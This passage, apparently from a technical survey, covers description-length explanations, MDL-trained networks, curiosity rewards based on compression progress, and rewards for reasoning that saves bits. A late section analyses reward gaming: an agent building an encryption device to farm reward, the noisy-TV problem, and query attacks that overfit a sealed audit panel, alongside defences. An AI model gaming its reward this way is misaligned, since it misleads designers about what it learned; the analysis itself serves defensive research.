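The Kolmogorov structure function separates the two. For a string $x$ and a budget of $\alpha$ bits, it finds the smallest set $S$ that contains $x$ and that a program of at most $\alpha$ bits can describe:

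$$h_x(\alpha) = \min_S \{\log_2 |S| : x \in S,\; K(S) \le \alpha\}.$$

The set $S$ acts as the explanation, and $\log_2 |S|$ is the number of bits needed to pick out $x$ from its members. If we use almost no bits to describe the set, the best set for the coin is all sequences of 1,000 tosses, which leaves 1,000 bits to specify. Another 10 bits are enough to state that exactly 100 tosses were tails, which leaves only about 464 bits, a saving of 536. After that, there is no more structure to find, and each further bit of description can at best halve the set, which saves one bit. Eventually the explanation is just a 474-bit list of all the tosses, with nothing left to specify.

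Describing the proportion of tails and listing the tosses therefore give the same total of 474 bits, so the total alone doesn't show that the first is the better explanation. Sophistication is the length of the shortest description of a set that brings the total to within a small allowance of its minimum. It is about 10 bits for the coin and about 474 for pi. This suggests rewarding the explanation with the smaller $L(E)$ when two totals are nearly equal.

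Neither the structure function nor sophistication is computable. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a substitute defined for observers with limited computing power. Like them, it separates the length of the model from the code length that remains in the data. One way to estimate it is to subtract the code length of the data under the final model from the prequential total. The paper calls this estimate convenient but not rigorous, so it is better for comparing training runs than for certifying how much structure a system has found.

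### Why short rules generalize

The Occam bound gives a reason to expect that the rule with the best two-part score will also be right about new cases. The argument relies on counting. If no code word is the beginning of another, so that a reader always knows where a description ends, at most $2^k$ rules have descriptions of $k$ bits or fewer. Because there are so few short rules, a bad one is unlikely to fit a lot of data by luck.

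Suppose a rule is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all cases. The probability that it gets $n$ independent cases right is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The probability that any of the $2^k$ rules with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ or more does so is at most $2^k e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a rule of length $k$ that fits all $n$ cases has an error of at most

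$$\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Suppose a 60-bit rule fits 1,000 cases without error. At 95% confidence, the numerator is $41.6 + 3.0$ and the bound is about 4.5%. There are about $10^{18}$ rules of 60 bits or less, but a rule that is wrong 4.5% of the time has only about one chance in $10^{20}$ of fitting all 1,000 cases, so it is unlikely that any rule that inaccurate would fit them all by luck.

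The guarantee weakens quickly as rules get longer. At 600 bits the bound is about 42%, which is hardly better than guessing on a yes/no question. For a lookup table of 1,000 bits it exceeds 69%, so the bound is not useful.

The bound implies that if we fix a small list of rules before seeing the data, a rule from that list is unlikely to fit 1,000 cases by accident. It doesn't imply that the world is simple, that a fitting rule exists, or that a fitting rule is more probable because it looks elegant to us. The derivation uses only the number of rules, not their meaning. We could fill a list with $2^{60}$ bizarre rules, give each a 60-bit label, and get the same guarantee for any that fits. The guarantee also holds for rules written in the grue language.

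The language must be fixed in advance because one chosen afterwards could give a one-bit name to whatever happened to fit. A similar problem may arise when the reader is a pretrained language model whose training text included the data, since rules that fit may then be short only because of that overlap. The designer would have to test the explanation on data that was not in the model's training text.

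The bound also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Yang, Li and colleagues point out that two rules can both fit the training data and have similar guarantees, yet disagree everywhere else. The bound covers "all emeralds are grue" for new emeralds examined before 2050. If all 1,000 measurements come from Earth, it doesn't extend to balls on the Moon. What-if questions often concern conditions that differ from those in the data, so the strongest argument for short explanations leaves out much of what the earlier definition of understanding requires.

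### Systems that select short explanations

Several systems choose their explanations by length, though they differ in how much of the explanation they charge for.

Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla, Roni Katzir and their coworkers use the strictest accounting. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) trained small networks that read strings one symbol at a time. They added the length of the network in bits to the code length of the training strings. The network's description lists every unit, connection and weight, and includes the type of each unit, which adds from 0 bits for a linear unit to 8 bits for a step function. Gradient descent, the usual training method, can't minimize this sum because the bit count doesn't change smoothly with the weights. Lan and colleagues instead used an evolutionary search, which mutated and selected among 125,000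 networks for 25,000 generations.

One task was to learn strings such as aaabbb, in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's. After 100 examples, the selected network was right at every step where the next symbol was certain, and Lan and colleagues proved that this holds for strings of any length. The best ordinary network reached 99.8%. On binary addition, again with 100 examples, the selected network reached 100% and the best ordinary network 74.9%. But the method could do poorly when the sample was small. With 100 examples of strings like aabbccdd, it reached only 68.6%, against 99.8% for an ordinary network. With 500 examples, it reached 99.9%.

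Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, asked whether training would keep a perfect solution if it started with one. Standard penalties keep weights small or few, but a tiny weight with many decimal places can hold a lot of information. Abudy and colleagues therefore write weights as fractions, so that 0.1 (1/10) takes few bits to encode and 0.02234 (1117/50,000) takes more. They ran the same evolutionary search on six artificial languages with the minimum description length (MDL) score, with two standard penalties, and with no penalty except a size limit. They also cite earlier work by Lan, Chemla and Katzir on LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, in which the perfect solution was a minimum of the MDL score but not of the scores with standard penalties.

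The MDL score did best on every language in this search. On four of the six, the selected network stayed within half a percent of the optimal test score. On the other two, the search replaced the perfect network with a smaller one that was 2% worse on the test. For strings of correctly matched parentheses and brackets, the perfect network took 579 bits and coded the training data in about 2,122, for a total of 2,701. Its replacement took 327 bits and coded the data in 2,130, for a total of 2,457, a saving of 244 bits. For a small fragment of English, the search cut the network from 870 bits to 414, and the smaller network fitted the training data as well as the perfect one did. However, it assigned zero probability to some correct continuations, which would have made its test code length infinite if Abudy and colleagues had not replaced the zeros with a tiny positive number.

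In both cases the score worked as designed. The sample contained too little evidence to offset the correct rule's extra length, so a shorter, slightly wrong rule scored better. When Abudy and colleagues allowed only the weights to change, the search kept a perfect network for the brackets. The alternatives were much worse, though. On the English fragment, test scores were 13% and 21% from the optimum with the standard penalties, and 39% from it with no penalty.

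CompressARC, from *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025), is less strict about what it counts. Liao and Gu built it for ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that each contain a few pairs of colored grids and another pair with one grid missing. They look for a short program that prints the whole puzzle. The program must reproduce every known grid but can print anything for the missing one, and that output is the answer. They hope the shortest program will fill in the missing grid by the same rule that the other pairs follow.

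Searching through all programs would take far too long, so Liao and Gu fix a template that contains a small neural network. For each puzzle, they start with random weights and use gradient descent to reduce the total number of bits needed to specify the network's input and correct its mistakes on the known grids. With 2,000 training steps, or about 20 minutes per puzzle, their method, CompressARC, solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles. A conventional network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of the 2025 ARC competition, lists CompressARC as the third-place winner of the paper award.

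Liao and Gu examined what information CompressARC's network kept on a puzzle that requires coloring boxes by their position. Of the 18 parts of the network's input, 14 ended up with no information. The other four contained the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colors to directions, much as a person would state the rule. In some repetitions, one of these four also lost all its information, and CompressARC typically did not recover the correct answer after that.

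The sum that CompressARC minimizes leaves out the network's 76,000 weights, which take up about 2.4 million bits at 32 bits each. *MADIL* (2025), which applies an explicit two-part code to the same puzzles, encodes an unexplained grid using $\log_2 10$ bits per cell plus the bits needed to state its height and width. A 30 by 30 grid then takes about 3,000 bits. If the weights are counted, they are much longer than the puzzles they explain, although a more efficient code for them might narrow the gap. Liao and Gu also designed the network by hand so that swapping colors or rotating a grid makes no difference to it. The result is good evidence that favoring short descriptions can find rules from very few examples, but it is partly due to a description language that suits the puzzles.

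*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures an explanation's length only by its number of steps. The paper trains a model called the Neural Theorizer (NEO) on pairs of observations, such as an object's position on a grid before and after some hidden moves. NEO explains each pair as a sequence of symbols from a small vocabulary whose meanings it learns during training. It selects the number of steps $k$ that minimizes the reconstruction error multiplied by $\lambda^k$. The paper calls this an MDL criterion, but the formula doesn't count bits, and someone has to choose $\lambda$.

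The test of NEO comes close to distinguishing an explanation from a lookup table. NEO infers a program from one pair, then has to apply it to a second pair produced by the same hidden moves. A rival model that stores its explanation as a single list of continuous numbers scored 0.975 on pairs it had just explained, but only 0.001 when it applied the same explanation to a new starting point, apparently because it had stored the answer in the numbers. NEO scored 0.933 on the second pair for combinations of moves that never appeared in training. It scored 0.845 on sequences of up to eight moves, after training on at most three.

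Arithmetic was harder. NEO was given pairs of integers related by multiplications by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and had to find the factors in order. On sequences longer than those in training it scored below 0.04, but sampling 1,024 candidate programs and taking a majority vote raised the score to between 0.52 and 0.71. So NEO had learned useful steps but often couldn't combine them on the first attempt.

Program lengths stayed close to the true ones even without a length penalty ($\lambda = 1$) and with a setting that favors longer programs ($\lambda = 0.8$). Raising $\lambda$ to 1.2 cut the score on new combinations from 0.976 to 0.160 in a version with 36 symbols. With this penalty, NEO used single symbols for whole sequences of moves, which shortened its explanations but left it unable to separate the moves and recombine them.

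## How to pay for compression during training

A designer who can measure code lengths could reward a system either for encoding its data in few bits or for reducing the number of bits it needs. If somebody else has fixed the data, the choice makes little difference. Suppose the data take 1,000 bits at the start of training, then 700, then 650. The rewards for progress are 300 and 50, which total 350. The system maximizes this total by making the final code as short as possible, which would also maximize a reward for using few bits.

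The choice matters when the system influences what it observes, as a robot does by moving and a language model may do by choosing which documents to read. For example, a robot might be able to point its camera at one of three things. The table gives invented figures for how many kilobits it needs to record a minute of video of each, before and after its model has learned what it can.

| View | Before learning | After learning | Progress |
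|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Television static | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| A swinging pendulum | 300 | 40 | 260 |

Rewarding the robot for its level of compression makes it go to the dark room and stay there. Counting the bits saved relative to the raw video doesn't help, because compressing video of the dark room saves nearly all of them. Rewarding prediction error makes the robot watch the static. Only a reward for progress makes it watch the pendulum, and only until it has learned how the pendulum swings. Schmidhuber also uses a dark room and a screen of white noise as examples of boring data, since neither allows further compression.

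He defines something's subjective beauty as its compressibility, and its interestingness as the rate at which that compressibility improves. A face close to the average of the faces an observer has seen takes few bits to encode, so it counts as beautiful. It remains interesting only while the observer is learning the regularity that makes it simple. We can use this distinction without accepting his theory of beauty.

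### Testing two compressors on the same history

Let $h(\le t+1)$ be everything the agent has observed up to time $t+1$, let $p(t)$ be its compressor at time $t$, and let $C$ be the cost in bits of recording a history with a given compressor. Schmidhuber's reward, in its simplest form, is

$$r(t+1) = C\big(p(t),\, h(\le t+1)\big) - C\big(p(t+1),\, h(\le t+1)\big).$$

The reward is the number of bits the old compressor needs to encode the history minus the number the new one needs. Both compressors have to encode the same history. If the designer compared the old compressor on yesterday's video with the new one on today's, a robot could earn a reward by walking from a busy street into a dark room, without learning anything.

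If $C$ counts only the code length of the data, the rewards over the agent's lifetime add up to the prequential code length minus the code length under the final model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* uses this difference to estimate learned structure. For the biased coin, the agent would receive only about 5 bits of reward in total, and none for the noise in the tosses.

The measure of compression can also include the compressor's length, as in a two-part code, and its running time. One of Schmidhuber's versions adds the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the running time saves one bit. This partly answers the worry about a student who has memorised the shortest theory of planetary motion but can't work out where Mars will be next week. However, a theory that takes a million times longer to use adds only about 20 bits.

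Testing both compressors on the full history takes longer as the history grows. Schmidhuber suggests doing some of this work in occasional "sleep" phases, and reports that the systems built so far used only parts of the history.

### The four components

Schmidhuber's theory requires a world model, a learning algorithm that improves the model, a measure of the improvement, and an action chooser. He illustrates it with an environment full of red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains white noise.

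When the agent opens a red box, its world model predicts the contents badly. The learning algorithm then finds the pattern and updates the model. The progress measure compares the old and new models on the same history, and the bits saved become the reward. The action chooser, a reinforcement learning algorithm, makes the actions that led to the reward more probable. Blue boxes give no reward, so the agent learns to open the next unopened red box, where it can expect to learn more.

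In Schmidhuber's scheme, the reward trains only the action chooser. The world model, which contains the explanation, improves through ordinary learning. The scheme is therefore mainly a way to choose data and experiments. For example, it could give an observer of the bleeding stone a reason to cut the stone in half.

Learning which actions to choose is difficult because improving and retesting the model takes time, so a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. The rewards also shrink as the agent learns, and Schmidhuber concedes that traditional reinforcement learning algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best policy under these conditions. He also sets aside the possibility that curiosity will harm the agent. Another danger is that an agent that can write its own data could plant patterns for itself to discover.

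### Coherence progress

Tom Schaul and his coworkers proposed a simpler measure, coherence progress, which rewards data that fit what the agent already knows. It uses a compressor that never learns, such as the file-compression program gzip. Graziano, Glasmachers and colleagues, in *Artificial Curiosity for Autonomous Space Exploration*, describe how a space probe could use it to decide which observations are worth sending to Earth. If $L$ is the length of a compressed record, the similarity of two records $a$ and $b$ is the number of bits saved by compressing them together:

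$$S(a,b) = L(a) + L(b) - L(a+b).$$

The coherence of a history of $n$ observations is the average similarity between its earlier and later parts, over every place where one could cut it in two:

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} S(h_{1:i},\, h_{i+1:n}).$$

Coherence progress is the increase in this average when a new observation arrives.

Suppose a rover records the temperature all day, and one day's record takes 900 bits, two days together take 1,100, and three take 1,300. The similarity of the first two days is $900 + 900 - 1{,}100 = 700$ bits, because the temperature rises and falls in much the same way on both. After the third day, cutting the history at either point gives $900 + 1{,}100 - 1{,}300 = 700$ bits again. The coherence hasn't changed, so adding the third day brings no reward. If the sensor breaks on the third day and records 900 bits of noise instead, one cut still gives 700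 bits but the other gives zero, so the average falls to 350 bits.

Like compression progress, coherence progress therefore gives low scores to both repetition and noise. It also attributes the reward to a particular observation. Graziano and colleagues point out that this attribution is harder with an adaptive compressor, because some progress comes from reorganising the model. An adaptive compressor can even make progress just by revisiting old data.

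The fixed compressor is also the main weakness. Gzip finds repeated strings, so it would never detect that a table of falling distances follows $d = 4.9t^2$. A measurement that conflicts with everything the agent knows also earns no reward at first, because compressing it together with the history saves no bits. It can raise the coherence only once later measurements resemble it. This may be acceptable for filtering images from a probe, but a system meant to replace its mistaken explanations needs to detect such measurements.

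### Does past progress predict future progress?

The agent can measure compression progress only after doing the computation, but it has to decide beforehand where to use its computing time. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether past progress helps predict future progress. They treat the data as a string and consider the shortest program that can print it within a given number of steps. If the limit is very low, the program may have to contain the whole string. Raising the limit makes shorter programs available, and each drop in length counts as a discovery. The problem is to predict, from the drops up to a given limit, whether the length will drop again at higher limits.

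The answer depends on which strings we expect to encounter. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three prior distributions, which they explain with a monkey typing at random:

- Under the length prior, the monkey types the string itself, so all that matters is how long the string is.
- Under the algorithmic prior, the monkey types a program and the string is the program's output. Strings with short programs are more probable.
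- Under the speed prior, the monkey types a time limit as well as a program, so strings that take long to compute are less probable.

Let $s$ be the stagnation length, which measures how much further the search has gone since the last drop, and let $n$ be the length of the string. Under both the length prior and the algorithmic prior, the probability of another drop is roughly

$$2^{-s + O(\log n)}.$$

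Each additional unit of stagnation therefore halves the probability, apart from a correction that grows with the logarithm of $n$. The size of the previous drop hardly matters, yet many practical systems choose tasks mainly by the size of recent progress on them.

The algorithmic prior predicts more progress than the length prior. If the current description is 41 bits longer than the point the search has reached, another drop is about 40 times as likely under the algorithmic prior, and the expected progress is about 410 times as large. Under the speed prior, the probability of another drop is practically zero, since a faster program would probably have turned up already.

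In the theorem, one more unit of stagnation means raising the time limit from the longest that any halting program of $k$ bits can run to the longest for $k+1$ bits. These limits grow faster than any computable function, so most of the running times are physically impossible. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore also ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple systems that can express any computation. They ran about 120 million programs in one system, 34 million in another and 2.3 billion in the third, for up to 100,000 steps each. The average remaining progress again shrank as stagnation increased, and was larger under the algorithmic prior. The results under the speed prior were less pessimistic than in the theory.

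This supports returning to whatever produced progress most recently and leaving what has stalled. But the outputs of short random programs may be a poor model of real training data. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect the whole history of progress to matter more for subjects such as weather and living organisms, where each discovery tends to reveal more puzzles.

### Paying for reasoning by the bits it saves

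Herrmann and Schmidhuber also apply their curve to language models. Each step of written reasoning adds computation, and the curve drops when a step reduces the number of bits needed to specify the right answer. A training program can measure this reduction and use it as a reward.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, do so with ordinary text, so nobody has to supply any answers. They choose a token $w$ at random from a document and show the model only the text before it, $u$. The model writes a thought $c$ and then predicts the token. If $P$ stands for the model's probabilities and $Q$ for those of a slightly older copy, the reward is

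$$r(c) = \log P(w \mid u, c) - \log Q(w \mid u).$$

The first term is the log-probability that the model assigns to the actual token after its thought. The second is the log-probability that the copy assigns to the same token without a thought. After each training step, the copy moves 0.1% of the way toward the model. With base-2 logarithms, the reward is the number of bits that the thought saves.

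Suppose a document says that a ball dropped from rest falls 19.6 metres in two seconds, and the model has to predict the token "19". The copy gives this token a probability of 0.05, so its code length is 4.32 bits. The table shows three possible thoughts with invented probabilities.

| Thought | Probability of "19" | Code length in bits | Reward in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distance is 4.9 times 2 squared, or 19.6 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 4.00 |
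| The distance is 4.9 times 2, or 9.8 | 0.01 | 6.64 | −2.32 |
| Physicists measure distance in metres | 0.05 | 4.32 | 0 |

The average reward is 0.56 bits. Training makes thoughts with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. The remark about metres therefore becomes less probable, even though it did no harm.

Every thought about the same token has the same baseline, so the baseline cancels when training subtracts the average reward. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that they let the copy lag to reduce reward hacking, but according to their published formulas, any other baseline that doesn't depend on the thought would produce the same updates. Training would therefore favor the least harmful thought even if every thought made the prediction worse than not thinking.

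The reward also doesn't penalize the length of the thought. This is defensible as a way to count bits, because the model writes the thought using only the earlier text. A receiver with the same model and random seed could therefore reproduce the thought without being sent anything. The model also can't save bits by copying the next token into its thought, since it doesn't have access to that token when it writes the thought.

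Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested RLP on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model. RLP raised the model's overall score on mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. Most of the difference was in science, where ordinary training lowered the average. In mathematics, RLP's gain was 1 point larger. To check whether the extra computation explained the result, they gave ordinary training 35 times as much text. On a slightly different average, ordinary training then reached 38.0% and RLP reached 43.4%.

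On a 12-billion-parameter model, the overall score rose from 42.8% to 61.3%, though the score on one set of competition problems fell from 70.6% to 57.2%. After both versions received the same further training, which included rewards for correct answers, the overall gap shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. These results are good evidence that training a model to save bits on ordinary text can teach it to reason in ways that improve its answers. The benchmarks score only the answers, so the results don't show whether the thoughts were good explanations.

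An earlier method, *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), rewards the model only if it guesses the next token correctly. A thought that raises the right token's probability from 0.05 to 0.30 earns nothing if the model still guesses another token. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that RLP scored 43.4%, compared with 41.7% for this method, on the same amount of text, and 42.9%, compared with 35.7%, with the same amount of computation.

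Researchers have since applied similar rewards to longer passages. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) first trains a model to imitate a teacher's thoughts inserted into ordinary text, then uses reinforcement learning to improve the thoughts the model writes before the next sequence. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) rewards reasoning by the log-probability the model assigns to a reference answer after that reasoning. This method needs reference answers but no program to check the model's own answers, so it also works for proofs and essays.

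Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that rewards equal to an answer's probability failed on long answers, while log-probability rewards worked in every setting they tried. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.80. The probability of the whole answer is about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. Raising each token's probability to 0.85 saves over 17 bits, but the probability of the whole answer is still below $10^{-14}$, so a reward equal to that probability would barely change.

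On mathematics problems with short answers, log-probability rewards worked at least as well as rewards for correct answers. The model's reasoning became shorter early in training and later recovered. On long answers that no program could check, the reasoning stayed very short, and the model did only about as well as one trained to predict the answers directly. This is a problem for any proposal to reward explanations, because the model earned its reward with almost no explanation. One possible cause is that this training also directly improves the model's prediction of the answer, so the model can save bits without reasoning better. RLP updates the model only through the tokens of the thought, and its results improved with longer thoughts, from an overall score of 11.5% with a limit of 64 tokens, well below the untrained model's score, to 42.2% with a limit of 2,048.

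*InfoMem* (2026) uses the same comparison for agents that read long documents and keep a written memory. It rewards an agent according to how much its memory raises the average log-probability of the tokens in the correct answer. The agent receives this reward only if it answers correctly, in addition to the usual reward for a correct answer.

### Rewards for short reasoning

Many training methods also reward models for reasoning briefly, mainly to save computing time. This reward depends on the number of tokens in the reasoning, not on the data. In the falling ball example, it would be higher for the useless remark about metres than for the correct calculation, and highest for an empty thought. The MDL rule also penalizes an explanation's length, but weighs this penalty against the bits the explanation saves in encoding the data.

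In *ConMax*, Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explicit length reward helps shorten reasoning. They trained a model to rewrite long solutions more briefly, then trained other models on the rewrites. A frozen language model scored each rewrite by the average log-probability of the answer given the rewrite, plus 1.2 times the average log-probability of the rewrite itself. Neither term rewards brevity, but the researchers prompted the rewriting model to condense the solution.

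For a 7-billion-parameter model, training on the rewritten solutions reduced the average output from 8,603 tokens to 4,906, while accuracy fell only from 54.2% to 53.5%. Using the prompt without the reward cut the output to 1,036 tokens, but accuracy fell to 38.1%. The reward was therefore more useful for preserving the important reasoning than for shortening the output.

Hu and colleagues then added a reward for the fraction of the original length removed. With a weight of 0.01, the average output was 4,880 tokens, almost the same as before, and accuracy was 52.0%. With a weight of 0.05, the average output grew to 5,185 tokens and accuracy fell to 50.9%. They suggest that the length reward was redundant because the prompt already included an instruction to compress, and that it may have discouraged the model from exploring better rewrites. They did not test the reward without that instruction,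 so it might still help in that case.

Rewarding longer reasoning has not worked well either. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried it to stop the reasoning from disappearing, the reasoning survived but performance got worse. It may work better to subtract an explanation's length once from the total bits it saves across many cases. Suppose stating $d = 4.9t^2$ takes 60 bits and saves 4 bits per measurement. Stating it isn't worthwhile for a single measurement, but over 50 measurements it saves 140 bits overall. A remark that helps with only one of the 50 still takes more bits to state than it saves.

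## How compression rewards are gamed, and what prevents it

The best-known example of an agent planting patterns for itself to discover comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, Schmidhuber proposed that an AI's goal should be to improve the compression of its sensory data. He expected such an AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky suggested at the same conference that the AI would instead build a device that encrypts a regular stream of ones and zeros with a secret key and later reveals the key.

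Suppose the device encrypts 10,000 ones with a random 128-bit key. Without the key, the result looks like coin tosses, so the agent needs about 10,000 bits to store it. Once the device reveals the key, the agent can store an instruction to encrypt 10,000 ones with that key instead. This takes 128 bits for the key and perhaps 200 more for the length and the encryption method, so the compression progress is about 9,700 bits. In the earlier example, stating $d = 4.9t^2$ saved 140 bits over 50 measurements, so the agent gets about 70 times as much reward from one round with the device as from finding the law of falling bodies.

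The device can then choose a new key and start again. A thousand rounds give the agent nearly 10 million bits of reward, though it has learned only a thousand random numbers. The progress formula allows this because the old and new compressors encode the same history and the new one compresses it better. Schmidhuber describes curiosity as a desire for regular data that allow compression progress because their "regularity was not yet known", and the encrypted data fit that description.

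### Why the trick needs a limited compressor

There are $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possible keys. An agent with unlimited time could try them all, keep the one that turns 10,000 ones into the stream it saw, and have a description of a few hundred bits before the device revealed anything. The stream's Kolmogorov complexity was small all along, so by that measure the key saves almost nothing. But an agent that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all, so until the device reveals the key, the stream looks random to any agent that could exist.

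*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) describes a similar example, which Looks credits to Steve Rayhawk. An agent stores a sequence of $2^n$ bits from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that expands a short seed into a long sequence that looks random. The agent then obtains the $n$-bit seed and replaces the sequence with the seed and the generator's code. Increasing $n$ makes the compression progress arbitrarily large, but Looks remarks that most people would find it very uninteresting.

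Penalizing running time helps less than it seems to. If a description's score includes the logarithm of its running time, the seed saves only about $\log n$ bits in Rayhawk's example, because trying every seed takes only about $n$ times as long as writing out the sequence. For the 128-bit key and 10,000 ones, the saving is a little over 100 bits by a similar calculation. However, both figures assume that the agent had already found the brute-force description and could rely on it. Looks points out that the compression-progress principle is meant for agents with too little computing power to do so.

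He proposes weighting the data by importance instead. Compressing the pseudorandom sequence would then earn nothing, while compressing books or pictures of faces would still be rewarded. This makes the reward less appealing, since somebody has to decide which data matter, just as Wilkenfeld's definition of understanding requires somebody to decide which information is useful. The weighting may also fail, because the device could encrypt a book.

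The closest published reply to Looks is probably a passage in which Herrmann and Schmidhuber respond to the objection that their theory ignores content. They say that taking content into account is like choosing a different prior. An experienced agent might expect noisy strings to stop yielding progress early and mathematical proofs to yield it steadily, which could help it predict where it will make progress. But an agent that had seen the encryption device a few times would correctly predict a lot more progress from it. An agent that followed their advice to return to whatever produced progress most recently would also go back to the device.

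### The noisy TV

Noise is an easier problem. The earlier example of a robot that watched static to earn a reward for prediction error is known as the noisy-TV problem. Herrmann and Schmidhuber explain that prediction error does not separate uncertainty that learning can reduce from randomness that it can't.

A fair die shows the difference between rewarding prediction error and rewarding compression progress. Its rolls have an entropy of 2.58 bits each, so no model can encode them in fewer bits on average. An agent rewarded for prediction error therefore earns about 2,580 bits over 1,000 rolls and can continue forever. If the reward is instead the reduction in the expected number of bits per roll, an agent whose first model needs 4 bits can earn at most 1.42 bits in total, however long it watches. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026)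 proves more generally that the total progress on any random source is at most the starting loss minus the source's entropy.

The limit applies to one fixed source. The encryption device avoids it by producing a new source in every round, each with thousands of bits to save. To prevent this, the designer has to stop the agent from choosing the data that determine its reward.

### Progress on a sealed audit

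Mittal and Gupta do this by measuring progress on a sealed audit, while the agent trains on whatever other data it likes. Let $\mathcal{E}(\theta)$ be the average loss of model $\theta$ on the audit, which is a code length if the loss is $-\log p$. The reward for an update is

$$r_t = \mathcal{E}(\theta_{t-1}) - \mathcal{E}(\theta_t).$$

The reward is signed, meaning that the agent loses reward when its audit result gets worse. Over $T$ updates, each intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

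$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \mathcal{E}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{E}(\theta_T).$$

If the audit loss goes from 5 to 3, up to 4 and down to 2, the rewards are 2, −1 and 2. They add up to 3, the difference between the first loss and the last, so the agent can't accumulate reward without improving on the audit. The encryption device earns it nothing unless decrypting streams helps with the audit data.

The designer has only a finite panel of test items, and a model can do better on those items than on the distribution they came from. Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between panel loss and true loss for any model the agent could reach. Panel loss can overstate the first model's true loss by at most $\Delta$ and understate the last model's by at most $\Delta$. The total reward therefore exceeds the true improvement by at most $2\Delta$, however many updates training takes.

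How small $\Delta$ is depends on how many models the agent can reach. For $N$ models, a loss between 0 and $R$, and $n$ randomly drawn test items, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Delta \le R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Mittal and Gupta use natural logarithms and cap the loss at about 4.6. With 1,000 models, 512 items and 95% confidence, the allowance $2\Delta$ is about 0.94. With 51,200 items, it falls to about 0.094. The measured deviation in their experiments shrank at close to this rate.

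A neural network can represent far more than 1,000 models. If we count every setting of a million 32-bit weights, by the formula we would need over 20 billion test items to bring $\Delta$ down to 0.1. Training probably explores only a small fraction of those settings, but we can't directly determine how small. The theorem still holds for large networks, but its guarantee may be too weak to be useful.

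### What happens when a condition fails

Mittal and Gupta also broke each condition on purpose and measured the result. They ran most of these tests with 20 random seeds.

If negative rewards are clipped to zero, an agent can learn something, forget it and learn it again, and receive a reward each time. A designer might clip them so that the agent isn't penalized for a temporary setback. But an agent whose loss goes from 5 to 3 to 4 to 2 then earns 4 instead of 3. When Mittal and Gupta cycled a model between states in this way, its audit loss ended slightly higher than it began. The unclipped rewards added up to −0.07, and the clipped rewards to 1.42.

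Scoring the agent on data it has selected for itself is much worse. Progress was between 29 and 30 when measured on the agent's own stream, but between 0.72 and 0.74 on the sealed audit, so the stream overstated the improvement by a factor of about 40. With the strongest bias in the choice of data, the audit result became slightly worse. This matters for Schmidhuber's original scheme, which tests the agent on its own history. The bits the agent saves there are real, but it also influences which data it is tested on.

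The agent can also memorise the panel. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a panel of 24 items, it improved by 2.39 on the panel but became worse by 1.50 on fresh data from the same source.

Keeping the items secret does not entirely prevent this, because the scores reveal information about them. An attacker can repeatedly change the model and keep each change that improves the score, but some of those changes will help only on the panel's items. With 8,000 queries to a panel of 200 items, the apparent improvement exceeded the true one by 3.24. The allowance $2\Delta$ was 1.64, and the attack exceeded it with all 20 seeds. The attack exceeded the allowance every time on panels of up to 800 items, but never on panels of 3,200 or more. This was a small test built to give the attacker a chance, and the attack stayed within the allowance on the panels used at full scale.

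Several known defences worked even on the small panel. Scoring each query on a fresh random part of the panel reduced the gap to 1.37. Rounding the scores, releasing a score only once, and using the Ladder each reduced the gap to zero. The Ladder is a method from machine-learning competitions that reports a new score only if it clearly beats the best so far.

These defences are hard to use as training rewards, though, because every reward is a released score. Rounding hides small improvements, so most updates would earn nothing, and an agent that sees only one score has no signal to learn from during training. In its usual form, the Ladder's reported score never falls, so the agent would no longer lose reward for getting worse. A large panel that the designer replaces from time to time may be more practical.

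The theorem also doesn't guarantee better answers, because a model can lower its loss without changing them. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions with 99% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. Its average code length is about 2.00 bits per question. If it lowers its confidence to 70%, the code length falls to 0.88 bits, though its answers are the same. The model has improved, since its confidence now matches its accuracy, but it doesn't understand the subject any better.

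### A small advantage in choosing what to study

Mittal and Gupta tested whether audit progress helps an agent choose its training data. They used 24 generators of colored-grid puzzles with learnable rules and 8 generators of pure noise. The same scheduling algorithm chose among the generators in every run, and only its reward changed. The table gives the final accuracy on active grid cells and the share of training spent on noise.

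| Method of choosing | Accuracy | Share spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable puzzles only | 0.391 | 0% |
| Audit progress | 0.387 | 21.9% |
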